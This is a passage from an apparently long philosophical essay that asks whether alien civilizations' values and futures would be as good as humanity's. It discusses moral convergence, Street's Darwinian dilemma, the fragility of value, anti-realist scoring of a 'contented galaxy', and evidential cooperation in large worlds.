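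Tomasik doubts that such missions will happen on any scale. Nobody has found alien animals, and most alien life may resemble bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone, and others might not pay for a mission unless they also wanted to mine the planet. Spreading life would be easier than rescuing it, since small capsules of microbes are simpler to send than probes that can manage an ecosystem. There may also be many more planets that could support life than already have it.

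Tomasik has a further objection based on energy. Life on a planet uses a tiny part of its star's output, and Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Suppose colonists ended all suffering on an Earthlike planet but used the star's whole output to run computers. If equal energy meant equal suffering, they would cause more suffering than they had ended if more than one part in two billion of their computing involved minds that suffered as much as wild animals do. He estimates a 70 percent chance that human colonization would increase total suffering.

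DiGiovanni grants that rescue could take few resources for a civilization that had already arrived. Mining a planet might also remove its wild animals without anyone intending it. He disagrees with Brauner and Grosse-Holz mainly about motives. They assume that our descendants will spend forty times as many resources on goals we would endorse as on goals directly opposed to ours. DiGiovanni thinks ten to one is the most anyone should assume, partly because people trying to help aliens might do so by greatly increasing the aliens' numbers, and so increase extreme suffering too. With his ratio, their estimate no longer favours human survival.

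### Shared values raise the stakes

An alien would need some concept of suffering to prevent or inflict it deliberately, though an alien without one could still cause suffering by accident. Soares therefore expects both the best and the worst alien futures to come from conscious species whose concerns overlap with ours. He thinks sadistic civilizations are fairly rare, though he notes that sentience and sadism can go together, as humans show.

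Tomasik sees the same danger in our descendants. Scientists and entertainers tend to simulate creatures like themselves, so minds simulated by our descendants would be more likely to have feelings we recognise than minds simulated by aliens. A humane civilization could therefore contain more suffering than an alien civilization that cared less but simulated only things that can't feel.

Understanding what others care about also makes it possible to threaten them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that an indifferent agent might create suffering to blackmail an altruistic one. They expect few resources to go toward this, because conflict leaves everyone worse off. Buhler suggests that conflict causing great suffering would be less likely if aliens cared more about suffering than our own AI did.

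Whether overlap is good then depends on how often it leads to help rather than harm, and on how much more suffering matters than happiness. Suppose a civilization spends forty times as much on creating happiness as on creating suffering, and each unit of spending produces the same amount of either. Anyone who gives suffering less than forty times the weight of happiness should prefer that civilization to one that creates neither. With DiGiovanni's ratio of ten to one, the limit falls to ten times. Nobody has measured either ratio for humans or aliens.

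## Whether reflection would lead aliens and humans to the same morality

A civilization that lasts for millions of years has time to reconsider its values. If careful thought leads every intelligent species to the same moral conclusions, it may matter little whether a species' ancestors lived in hives or in families. Some moral realists expect something like this. It would reassure people who worry about which species settles space, but it depends on several claims that philosophers dispute.

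### Four conditions

The convergence claim is that humans and aliens would end up with the same values if both knew enough and reflected for long enough, because both would discover what is right. For this to happen, moral truths must exist, apply equally to all rational beings, be discoverable through reflection, and motivate those who discover them to follow them.

If each of the four conditions has a 70 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so convergence can be unlikely even when each condition is likely. These chances depend on what moral truths would be like. The table uses illustrative figures to compare three people who are equally confident that moral truths exist.

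| Condition, given the ones above it | No view about what moral truths are like | Thinks they resemble arithmetic | Thinks they are remote from what anyone wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truths exist | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| They bind all rational beings alike | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Reflection can discover them | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Discovery moves those who make it | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| All four | 24% | 48% | 9% |

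If moral truths resemble arithmetic, then when one of the later conditions holds, the others tend to hold too, which doubles the total. But the more independent moral truths are of everyone's desires, the less reason there is to expect that discovering them would change anyone's behavior.

### Reason and arithmetic

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the most ambitious case for moral convergence. According to a review of *On What Matters, Volume III* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his *On What Matters* began as an attempt to show that three rival traditions were approaching the same truths. Kantian ethics looks for principles that everyone could rationally will, contractualism for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialism for rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Parfit argued that the best versions of all three lead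 to the same principles.

He also claimed that we and others would have similar beliefs about what matters under ideal conditions, in which everyone knew the relevant facts, used the same moral concepts, understood the arguments and was free from distorting influences. He accepted that if deep disagreement would remain even then, it would be hard to believe that anyone can recognise moral truths by intuition.

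All three traditions come from humans with broadly similar moral feelings, so their agreement is weak evidence about what an intelligent termite would conclude. The condition about distorting influences could also make the claim impossible to test, because realists could dismiss any alien who disagreed with them as a victim of distortion.

Peter Singer came to moral realism partly through reading Parfit's drafts. For decades he had followed his Oxford teacher R. M. Hare, who thought that moral judgements are a kind of command that must apply to everyone in the same position. A slave owner who defends slavery must therefore accept that it would be right to enslave him if the positions were reversed. Hare thought this requirement came from the meaning of moral words. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018), Singer says he was never comfortable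 with this, because the slave owner can simply stop using moral words. Aliens might never have had such words, so they and humans would converge on the same morality only if the requirement came from reason itself.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed moral axioms that he considered self-evident. He held that one moment of a life matters as much as another, that what is right for one individual is right for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances, and that one individual's good matters no more than the equal good of another. None of these axioms mentions humans, so a thoughtful alien could consider them as easily as we can. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) draw on Sidgwick to argue that reason favours impartial benevolence over self-interest.

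If this principle can be known a priori, meaning without observing the world, then rational beings should tend to converge on it. Crisp (2025) sets out this reasoning in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which revisits their paper of the same title. Natural selection need only favour the general ability to reason, which clearly helps animals survive, rather than belief in the principle itself. Similarly, humans can prove mathematical theorems that never helped their ancestors survive.

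Aliens and humans could disagree about ethics even though they would presumably agree that 7 + 5 = 12. Mathematicians can agree on what follows from a set of axioms even when they work with different sets. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a point outside a given line runs parallel to it, while other consistent geometries have none or many. Alien moralists who started from different axioms could likewise reason perfectly and reach different conclusions. There is also no test for a mistaken moral axiom comparable to a bridge falling down because of an arithmetic mistake. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson object to treating ethical premises like mathematical ones, as if they were independent of human evolution.

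Crisp imagines two distant planets, one whose inhabitants are willing to sacrifice something valuable for no reason and another whose inhabitants give no special weight to their own good. He finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the first group, which suggests that maximizing value has a stronger claim on rational beings than self-interest does. He also thinks no reasonable person can deny that there is a reason to produce the most happiness, other things being equal.

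That principle may well be the best candidate for one that every rational species would accept. But its clause "other things being equal" allows rights, desert and loyalty to outweigh happiness, so two species could both accept it and still disagree about almost every real decision.

Philosophers who defend convergence still disagree with one another about morality. According to a review of *The Point of View of the Universe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results, but Parfit's account of convergence excludes that view. Crisp thinks philosophers who face such disagreement among equals should suspend judgement about their own positions.

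### The Darwinian dilemma

The best-known argument against this kind of realism is in Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value. Most people think that their survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Animals with these tendencies left more offspring. If humans had evolved more like lions, Street suggests, men might often feel that they ought to kill children who were not their own, and women might not hold it against them. She then asks realists how these selective pressures relate to moral truth.

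If evolution's influence on human values is unrelated to moral truth, it has pushed those values around as wind and tides push a boat that is trying to reach Bermuda. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Street argues that reflection can't fix this, because people can assess some of their values only by relying on others, and evolution would have corrupted most of those too.

Removing contradictions from their moral beliefs would not by itself lead aliens and humans to the same morality. Suppose a human philosopher and a termite philosopher each spend a million years doing this. The human may end up with a consistent morality based on individual rights, and the termite with an equally consistent one based on the good of the colony.

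The realist can instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. Street considers this bad science. Noticing a predator helps an animal survive because the predator could kill it, but a moral truth of the kind Parfit believed in has no effect on the animal's survival. A simpler explanation is that parents who felt they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. This also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many now reject on reflection.

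Some philosophers still defend the idea that evolution tracked moral truth. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to this idea fail. Even if he is right, aliens wouldn't necessarily agree with us. Selection favoured very different behaviour in the ancestors of termites and primates, so anyone who thinks selection led both lineages to moral truth has to show that the same moral principles can support both ways of life.

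Parfit suggested that humans evolved to respond to reasons, just as cheetahs evolved to run fast. He also argued that animals didn't need to evolve the belief that pain is bad, because they were already strongly motivated to avoid pain. If so, the belief might come from reasoning, and that reasoning might have led to a truth, but his argument doesn't show that it did.

The philosopher David Enoch replied in 2010 that human values could match moral truths even if neither caused the other. If survival is at least somewhat good, animals' values will tend to be roughly correct, because selection favours animals that value whatever helps them survive. Reflection can then improve those values. Critics object that the argument assumes survival is good, which is the kind of value judgement evolution would have produced anyway.

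A philosopher from a termite-like alien species could assume that the colony's survival is good and the individual's is not, observe that selection had made her species value its colonies, and conclude that evolution had led them to the truth. Humans could use the same argument to defend their own values. Enoch's reply might entitle both species to trust their starting assumptions, but it gives no reason to think that reflection would lead them to the same morality.

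De Lazari-Radek and Singer's response is more useful for predicting convergence, because they abandon the values that evolution explains best. They accept that selection made us favour ourselves and our families, and take this as a reason to distrust such partiality. Evolution seems less able to explain impartial benevolence, since a parent who cared no more for her own children than for strangers would probably leave fewer descendants. If evolution can't explain the belief in impartial benevolence, perhaps reason does. Aubé Beaudoin (2015), in *La réponse naturelle*, classes their response as one that accepts that selection and moral truth are unrelated but denies that scepticism follows.

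Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, identifies a serious gap in this response. Impartial benevolence requires giving everyone's good equal weight but does not specify what is good for anyone. The belief that pain is bad is about as clearly a product of evolution as any moral belief could be, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits favouring one's family, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad, which would leave benevolence with nothing to promote.

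Two species could therefore be perfectly impartial and still want very different futures. One might fill its galaxies with intense pleasure, while the other might think a good life consists of completing difficult tasks, whether or not anyone enjoys them. Each would regard the other's galaxies as largely wasted.

### When "good" refers to different things

In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, adapted from an earlier one by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet whose inhabitants use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. If a visitor from Earth says that water is H₂O and a local denies it, they aren't disagreeing, because they are talking about different liquids.

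Horgan and Timmons adapted this thought experiment to morality. They supposed that what humans call "right" ultimately depends on which acts have the best results. People on Moral Twin Earth also use the word "right" to praise acts and decide what to do, but what they call "right" depends on whether an act respects certain duties. This might be because they feel more guilt and less sympathy than humans do. A human might then call it right to lie to save a patient's life, while someone from Moral Twin Earth calls it wrong.

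Some realists think moral words refer to natural properties much as "water" refers to H₂O. On a simple version of this view, the two speakers are both correct and are merely talking about different properties. Horgan and Timmons find this hard to believe because the speakers still seem to disagree about whether to tell the lie. They conclude that this theory of moral language is wrong.

Either way, the example is a problem for convergence. If the words refer to different properties, each species could discover its own moral truths, which would violate the condition that moral truths bind everyone alike. If the speakers really disagree, something other than the natural properties that guide each species' use of the word must make one of them right. Parfit would have accepted that conclusion, because he thought moral truths were not natural facts. But he would need to explain how two species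 with such different feelings could both detect them. His ideal conditions also assume that everyone uses the same moral concepts, and meeting that condition with aliens could be most of the difficulty.

The philosopher Michael Ruse raised a similar question in the title of his 1985 essay *Is rape wrong on Andromeda?* His general view of ethics implies that the answer depends on how the Andromedans evolved. In Sommers's *An Interview with Michael Ruse*, he denies that there is any ultimate truth about morality, which he calls "an invention of the genes". He and E. O. Wilson had earlier described ethics as "an illusion put in place by natural selection" that helps people cooperate. In *Evolutionary Theory and Christian Ethics*, Ruse says Darwinism points to "an essential relativism about morality".

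Suppose a human visitor sees what looks like forced mating, but it causes no fear or injury and goes against nobody's wishes. It would not be rape, and a realist could accept it without giving up any principle. The case is harder if the victims suffer as human victims do but their society approves. A realist would say the society is mistaken. On Ruse's view, there would be no independent fact for it to be mistaken about, although humans could still condemn what it did.

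### Knowing what is right without caring

Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people. Internalists think they do, so anyone who sincerely believes stealing is wrong will be at least somewhat less inclined to steal. Externalists think someone could believe this and not care. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, 2025) suggests that something like this happens when people come to believe they ought to give to charity but still don't.

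If externalists are right, an alien civilization could study ethics for a million years, discover the whole truth, and keep doing things it knew were wrong, because that knowledge need not motivate it to stop. Its engineers might agree with ours about how much suffering a new kind of computer would cause, and build it anyway because it was cheap.

Internalism rules out by definition aliens who hold moral beliefs and are indifferent to them, but it hardly makes convergence more likely. An internalist would say that indifferent aliens have no moral beliefs, however accurately they could list which acts were wrong. The aliens' failure would then be one of discovery instead of motivation, but they would behave the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if moral beliefs do motivate, people may avoid learning truths that would cause them to act against their interests. For example, a society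 that profited from machines that suffered might decide not to investigate whether they did.

### Agreement for other reasons

Aliens and humans might share some moral principles even if no moral truths exist. Similar evolution could give them similar feelings, such as attachment to their young. They could also face similar bargaining problems, and repeated trade could lead both to value keeping promises. Such agreement would make aliens easier to live with, but it wouldn't support moral realism, because evolution and bargaining would explain it without moral truths.

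Moral agreement among species is much better evidence of moral truth when neither evolution nor bargaining would be likely to produce it. Suppose somebody thinks moral realism is as likely to be true as false, and then learns that several alien species independently consider it wrong to break promises. If the chance of finding this is 90 percent if realism is true and 80 percent if it is false, the probability of realism rises only from 50 to about 53 percent. Suppose they instead learn that these species independently came to care about animals and machines that could never do anything for them in return. If the chance of that is 50 percent if realism is true and 5 percent if it is false, the probability rises from 50 to about 91 percent. The chances used in this example are guesses.

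The agreement humans have reached is mostly of the less informative kind. De Lazari-Radek and Singer find support for universal benevolence in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism. Crisp points out that these traditions generally base benevolence on reciprocity or social roles, which is very different from giving every individual's happiness equal weight. Natural selection would also lead us to expect reciprocity. The traditions influenced one another too, so they are not five independent discoveries.

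### Whether even humans would converge

If humans wouldn't agree with one another after long reflection, there is less reason to expect aliens to agree with us. In *Convergence and Compromise*, part of MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people with power are unlikely to both understand correctly what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They think this holds even under reasonably favourable conditions, where advanced AI helps everyone reason and no values are locked in early.

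People today agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any goal. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the agreement to break down once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. Someone who cares only about pleasure might want to create minds in uniform bliss, while someone who cares about satisfying preferences might consider those minds nearly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking away from a shared starting point. Two walkers whose directions differ by five degrees are less than a metre apart after ten metres, but nearly nine miles apart after a hundred miles.

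Moral progress over the last few centuries doesn't reassure Moorhouse and MacAskill much. Modern people approve of the process that produced modern values because they hold those values. Many societies also adopted them under pressure. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Past victims could often campaign for themselves, but chickens can't, and future engineers could design digital minds never to complain.

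In their main argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider realism and anti-realism separately. If realism is true, they think people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the correct morality would probably strike most people as very strange, so many might refuse to act on it. If anti-realism is true, what people ought to do is closer to what they already want, but little would make their wants converge. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to choose among an enormous range of possible experiences and decide which kinds of brain or computer produced the most valuable ones. They might also disagree about how to reflect, such as how much to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory.

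This argument is stronger against complete agreement than against partial agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so in their view even small moral differences can lose much of it. Someone who would be satisfied with a lot of happiness and little suffering needs much less convergence. Humans and aliens could differ too much to achieve most of the possible value and still both avoid causing terrible suffering.

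If moral realism is true and reason can discover moral truths from any starting point, aliens might be about as likely as humans to find them. If values depend on starting points, our descendants are more likely than aliens to share our values, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue. Moorhouse and MacAskill, however, expect even humans' values to diverge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade between people whose moral views never converge. Suppose that a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible, while everyone else wants a pleasant version of ordinary life. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider cases in which as few as one person in a million, weighted by power, has the correct moral view and acts on it. Humans and aliens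 could make a similar bargain without either species changing its mind, as long as they wanted sufficiently different things and could trust each other to keep the agreement.

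## How to value an alien future if there are no moral facts

A bargain over galaxies could give humans and aliens most of what each wanted, but it wouldn't show how good the aliens' share was. A moral realist can hope to learn that from the moral facts. A moral anti-realist thinks there are none, but she can still consider some futures better than others and care about beings other than humans, though people sometimes infer otherwise.

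Suppose Lena is an anti-realist who prefers a galaxy of happy aliens to a galaxy of tortured ones. She can keep that preference unless she also believes that preferences must be backed by a fact outside anyone's mind, and anti-realism doesn't include that belief. Soares adds that even a value system written into the cosmos would give us no reason to follow it. If explorers found a pile of sand that happened to spell out a set of goals in Morse code, they wouldn't adopt those goals.

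Lena has only her own values to judge by, but those values may give an alien's pain as much weight as her own pain. Anyone who concludes that she can care only about humans is confusing the values she judges by with the beings she cares about.

### One galaxy, three standards

An anti-realist could judge an alien future by her own idealized values, by the idealized values of humanity, or by an impartial standard that counts every agent's goals or welfare equally, whatever its species. Yudkowsky calls his version of the second option "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, insofar as their wishes would agree.

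Imagine a galaxy of sentient aliens who are content all their lives. They make no art, have no friends, and are so alike that any of them could replace any other. Let an empty galaxy score 0 and a galaxy of flourishing human-descended people score 100. The other scores here are invented.

Lena might give the aliens' galaxy 90 if her idealized values turn out to be about pleasure alone, but 10 if they are mostly about friendship, art and individuality.

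Humanity's score depends on how we combine the views of people who disagree. If 30 percent of people would give the galaxy 90 after reflection and 70 percent would give it 10, the average is 34, but a majority vote gives 10. Yudkowsky's proposal gives most weight to wishes that people share. In this example, everyone agrees that the galaxy is better than an empty one, but they disagree about how much better.

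Under an impartial standard, a future loses no points for being alien. If the standard measures welfare, and welfare consists of contentment, the galaxy scores about 100. If it measures whether goals are fulfilled, the galaxy also scores 100, provided the aliens want to live this way.

| Standard | Score for the contented galaxy | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Lena's own values | 90 or 10 | Whether she would value more than pleasure on reflection |
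| Humanity's values | 34, 10 or just "above 0" | How to combine people who disagree |
| Everyone's welfare | About 100, or much less | Whether contentment is enough for a good life |
| Everyone's goals | 100, or much less | Whether the aliens want this life, and whether earlier generations' goals count |

A machine civilization that has goals but no experiences matters if we count goals, but not if we count welfare. If we count goals and give every agent an equal say, a civilization could increase its influence a millionfold by copying each member a million times. An anti-realist can't appeal to moral facts to decide what to count or how to treat copies, so she has to rely on her own values even when she tries to be impartial.

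### Whether a single loss can ruin a future

Yudkowsky would probably judge the contented galaxy more harshly than Lena does. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail, including the ways humans revise their morality. "A single blow and all value shatters," he writes, though he thinks only some losses would have this effect.

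Yudkowsky gives three examples. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of love or discovery, but didn't care whether the feeling was accurate, might spend eternity believing it had found the perfect partner without ever meeting anyone. A mind that cared about everything except experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, although he isn't certain that such a mind is possible.

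The claim depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose there are five parts, each scored from 0 to 1. If the total is their average, a civilization that scores 0 on one part and 1 on the rest still gets 0.8. If the total is their product, that civilization gets 0, and one that scores 0.8 on all five gets 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that at least a few parts multiply.

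Yudkowsky also explains why other minds might not want novelty for its own sake, even though that desire seems so useful. Any intelligent agent has to explore to find out what works, but most would explore only while it improved their results and then repeat the best option they had found. He considers the human desire for novelty an accident of how evolution built us.

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim covers every alien, because aliens inherit nothing from human morality. But his main example of a ruined future is a universe full of paperclips, and evolved aliens should have more in common with us than a paperclip-making machine. He also named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as perhaps the most important human qualities, and said we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these three. The contented aliens are conscious and may have sympathy, but they never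 seem to get bored.

The best general argument that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds behind the examples, in *An even deeper atheism*, is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Sweetness was a fair guide to nourishment among the foods our ancestors could gather, but the sweetest substances a chemist can make have almost no nutritional value. Similarly, two sets of values might agree about ordinary situations but disagree completely about the extreme ones that a powerful civilization could create.

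Whether this happens depends on what the extremes are like. Suppose two ways of scoring futures have a correlation of 0.9, and the scores follow bell curves. A civilization picks a future five standard deviations above average on its own score. If the correlation holds at the extremes, the expected value of the other score is 4.5 standard deviations above average (0.9 × 5), which is nearly as good. If the correlation disappears there, the expected value is only average, and an average arrangement of matter is worth very little. Carlsmith thinks anyone who claims value is fragile needs to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

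Carlsmith also mentions researcher Katja Grace's complaint that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference. Removing boredom altogether is a drastic change, but a species that got bored half as quickly as we do might build a future we would like very much. Not all humans share Yudkowsky's verdicts, either. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that were not real.

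### Caring about aliens without being indifferent to what they want

Soares argues that even if human values are what make a future good, preferring them isn't provincial, because cosmopolitanism, or caring about all sentient beings wherever they come from, is itself a human value. He thinks value is fragile, but he also hopes for a future full of strange minds. In his view, cosmopolitanism doesn't require averaging all possible goals or being equally happy with whatever anyone does with a galaxy.

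Soares imagines ant-like aliens who would gladly kill us but can't, so they trade with us instead. They are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a younger species living in their territory. Soares thinks humans should bargain for the Fuzzies' lives rather than fight, since war wastes resources, but shouldn't compromise with the ants by caring less about the Fuzzies. Humans could also be fond of the ants, even though the ants would never be fond of humans. He takes this one-sidedness as a sign that cosmopolitan values are ours and not universal.

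Soares guesses that a universe run according to a random alien species' idealized values would be much better than an empty one, but much worse than one run according to humanity's. He would still like to meet aliens, even if that left humans with less space, because the encounter would enrich both sides and fairness matters to humans. But if our region had three times the resources of the aliens', an even split would require giving them a third of our stars, and he thinks this would probably lose more value than the fairness was worth.

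This shows that a person can consistently care about aliens and still prefer some alien goals to others, but not that humanity would be cosmopolitan after reflection. Soares expects it would, and cites the widening of moral concern over human history, but factory farming is evidence against this. If someone's idealized values turned out to be narrow, nothing in his argument would require them to care about the Fuzzies.

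### Whether other humans pass the same test

Carlsmith asks why anyone who distrusts alien values on these grounds should trust other people's. The argument about extremes does not depend on species. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then separate. Almost every theory condemns stealing from the poor, but the theories differ widely about what an ideal universe would be like.

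Two people with similar upbringings and education could disagree widely about how good the contented galaxy is. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might consider it nearly perfect. A negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, would consider it no better than an empty galaxy, since neither contains any suffering.

Carlsmith extends the reasoning to Lena herself. Her values will change a little if she reads a novel or falls in love, so she would have to distrust even her future self. He doesn't believe this conclusion, and expects that a great many people would create something far better than paperclips. But he thinks that anyone who cites the fragility of value as a reason to distrust other minds should explain why it isn't also a reason to distrust humans. They usually reply that humans would agree after reflection, but nobody has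 established this empirical claim, as the disagreements among human philosophers suggest.

If value is extremely fragile, "humanity's idealized values" is not much use as a standard, because people would divide into groups that found one another's ideal futures almost worthless. If value is robust enough for humans to like one another's futures, some alien futures may be good too. Someone could still hold that all humans' values are close enough and all aliens' values are too far away, but they would need a way to measure the distance between values and a cutoff.

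Carlsmith also suspects that much of the apparent danger comes from imagining one agent in control of everything. People with different values live together tolerably well because none of them has that much power. One reader added that population growth fills the world with people who don't share our values, yet most of us are not worse off for it. These points are somewhat reassuring about aliens who live and trade with humans. They are less relevant to a distant galaxy that only aliens will ever use, because its value depends entirely on what they do there.

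### Treating both species alike

Riché suggests a more even-handed approach for impartial anti-realists. If they value some things only because humans value them, they should also value things only because aliens value them. Someone who thinks the future should include music because people love it should also want it to include an art of smells that aliens love, even if no human could enjoy it.

By this reasoning, Lena would be wrong to mark down the contented galaxy for lacking friendship, unless she thinks friendship is good even for those who don't want it. Asking her whether she thinks so is a good way to test which standard she really holds. Many people would say the aliens are missing something, and so would be judging by human values even while trying to be impartial.

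The symmetry doesn't require approval of everything aliens do. Yudkowsky's baby-eaters prize their custom of eating their children, but the children badly want to live, and an impartial standard counts them too. If someone opposes suffering for its own sake, and not because humans happen to dislike it, Riché's principle also gives them no reason to tolerate suffering that aliens approve of.

Anti-realism does not require anyone to accept Riché's principle. Soares could reply that it gives too much weight to goals nobody would miss, such as a machine's wish for more paperclips. The principle appeals mainly to people who already want a standard that aliens could also accept.

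### Uncertainty about one's own values

Lena doesn't know what she would want after long reflection, and this gives her a reason to value the aliens' galaxy more than she does now. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she would come to care mainly about friendship and art, a 20 percent chance that she would care only about pleasure, and a 30 percent chance that she would count everyone's goals equally. If she weights each possible score by its probability, the galaxy gets

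$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 100 = 53$$

This is more than five times the score she would give it under the outlook she considers most likely. In the same way, she could include a chance that moral realism is true, using whatever score she thinks the moral facts would support.

The calculation assumes that 100 means the same thing under each outlook, and there may be no way to check this. If the stakes seem ten times higher to someone who loves friendship than to someone who counts goals, the answer changes a lot. Lena could avoid the problem by acting only on the outlook she thinks is most likely, but she would then ignore a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

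Uncertainty can also count against aliens. If Lena thinks she might come to see the loss of individuality as worse than emptiness, she should include a negative score. If she gives that possibility a 10 percent chance and a score of −100, and takes the 10 percentage points from the 50 percent she gave to friendship and art, the total falls from 53 to 42.

### Cooperating with civilizations nobody will meet

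Lena might have reason to give alien values some weight even if she were certain she didn't share them. The argument for this, now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, comes from Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). It starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose either to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or to defect, which gives themselves $5. They care only about their own money, and they know they all reason in similar ways.

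| | The other 19 cooperate | The other 19 defect |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $38 | $0 |
| You defect | $43 | $5 |

Defecting earns you $5 more whatever the others do, so causal decision theory, which compares only the effects of each choice, recommends it. But people who reason alike will probably choose alike, and then they will all get either $38 or $5. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about the others' choices, and recommends cooperating. The players don't have to be copies of one another. If choosing to cooperate raises your estimate of each other player's chance of cooperating by *p*, you can expect to gain 19 × $2 × *p*, which is more than the $5 you give up if *p* is above about 13 percentage points.

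The universe may be vast or even infinite, so it probably contains a great many civilizations that can never affect one another. Some of their members will think about the same problem. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to people elsewhere with other values. On a distant planet, someone who cares about art lives among plenty of it and could easily relieve a lot of suffering. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to promote what the other values is evidence that the other will do the same.

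In Oesterheld's simplest model, *n* agents all make the same choice. Each can gain *b*ᵤ for its own values or give *b*ₒ to each of *k* others picked at random. If everyone gives, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from each of the *n* gifts, so it expects to receive *n* × *k*/*n* × *b*ₒ = *kb*ₒ. Giving is better if *kb*ₒ is greater than *b*ᵤ. The agents who benefit from Lena's gift don't have to repay her, since her return comes from others who reason as she does.

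Real agents would be much less alike, but Oesterheld thinks their large number makes up for this. If Lena's cooperation made each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, she could expect ten million more of them to do so. Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what she does, but there are limits to how common that could be, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

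However, larger numbers of agents also increase the losses from cooperating. Suppose a billion distant agents share Lena's values and a billion have different ones, and that each can produce 1 unit for its own values or 3 for the other side's. If her cooperation makes those who share her values 1 percent more likely to cooperate, her values lose 10 million units. To offset this, her cooperation must also make the other agents at least a third of 1 percent more likely to cooperate. Whether cooperating benefits her values therefore depends on how closely her choices track those of agents who disagree with her, compared with those of agents who agree.

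In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), the researcher Lukas Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least 10 percent as much evidence about what people who don't share his values will do as about what people who do share them will do. On that guess, he should care at least 10 percent as much about the other people's values as about his own. That figure is for disagreements among humans. For aliens he gives only a rough upper limit. In an earlier draft, *Implications of ECL*, he says he would be surprised if a random alien species' values deserved more than half as much weight as ours. He thinks the case for giving weight to the values of misaligned AIs is weaker still, since their minds and circumstances probably differ more from ours.

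Suppose Lena's own values give the contented galaxy a score of 10 and the aliens' values give it 100. If she gives the aliens' values a weight of one half, her score rises to 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60. With a weight of one tenth, it rises only to 20. If beings with those values never reasoned about distant cooperation, helping them would not be evidence that anyone was helping her, so she would have no reason of this kind to add anything. Finnveden also limits the argument to people with what he calls universe-wide values. These people care about events far beyond their reach, enough that those events would dominate their decisions if they could influence them.

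Many philosophers reject the argument at the start because they accept causal decision theory. Lena's choice can't change anything in a galaxy she will never reach, and they think the evidence it gives her about what others do is not a reason to make it.

Others accept the decision theory but doubt that it changes what anyone should do. Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if they have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Even one person might respond differently to the same idea on different days. He concludes that the agents whose choices track Lena's either roughly share her values, so she has little to trade with them, or have values she can't predict. If she tried to help them anyway, she would be more likely to waste her effort than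 to gain. Buhler later wrote that his essay might no longer reflect his views and that DiGiovanni had made the same case better. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

Oesterheld anticipated part of this objection. He thinks people with quite different goals can use the same decision theory, so values and ways of reasoning should often vary independently. That is plausible for the broad question of whether to cooperate at all, which an alien could face in much the same form as Lena, but less so for detailed decisions about whom to help and how. Finnveden accordingly suggests only basic guesses about what aliens want, such as more space and neighbours who prefer cooperation to conflict.

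## Whether distant human descendants would be closer to us than aliens

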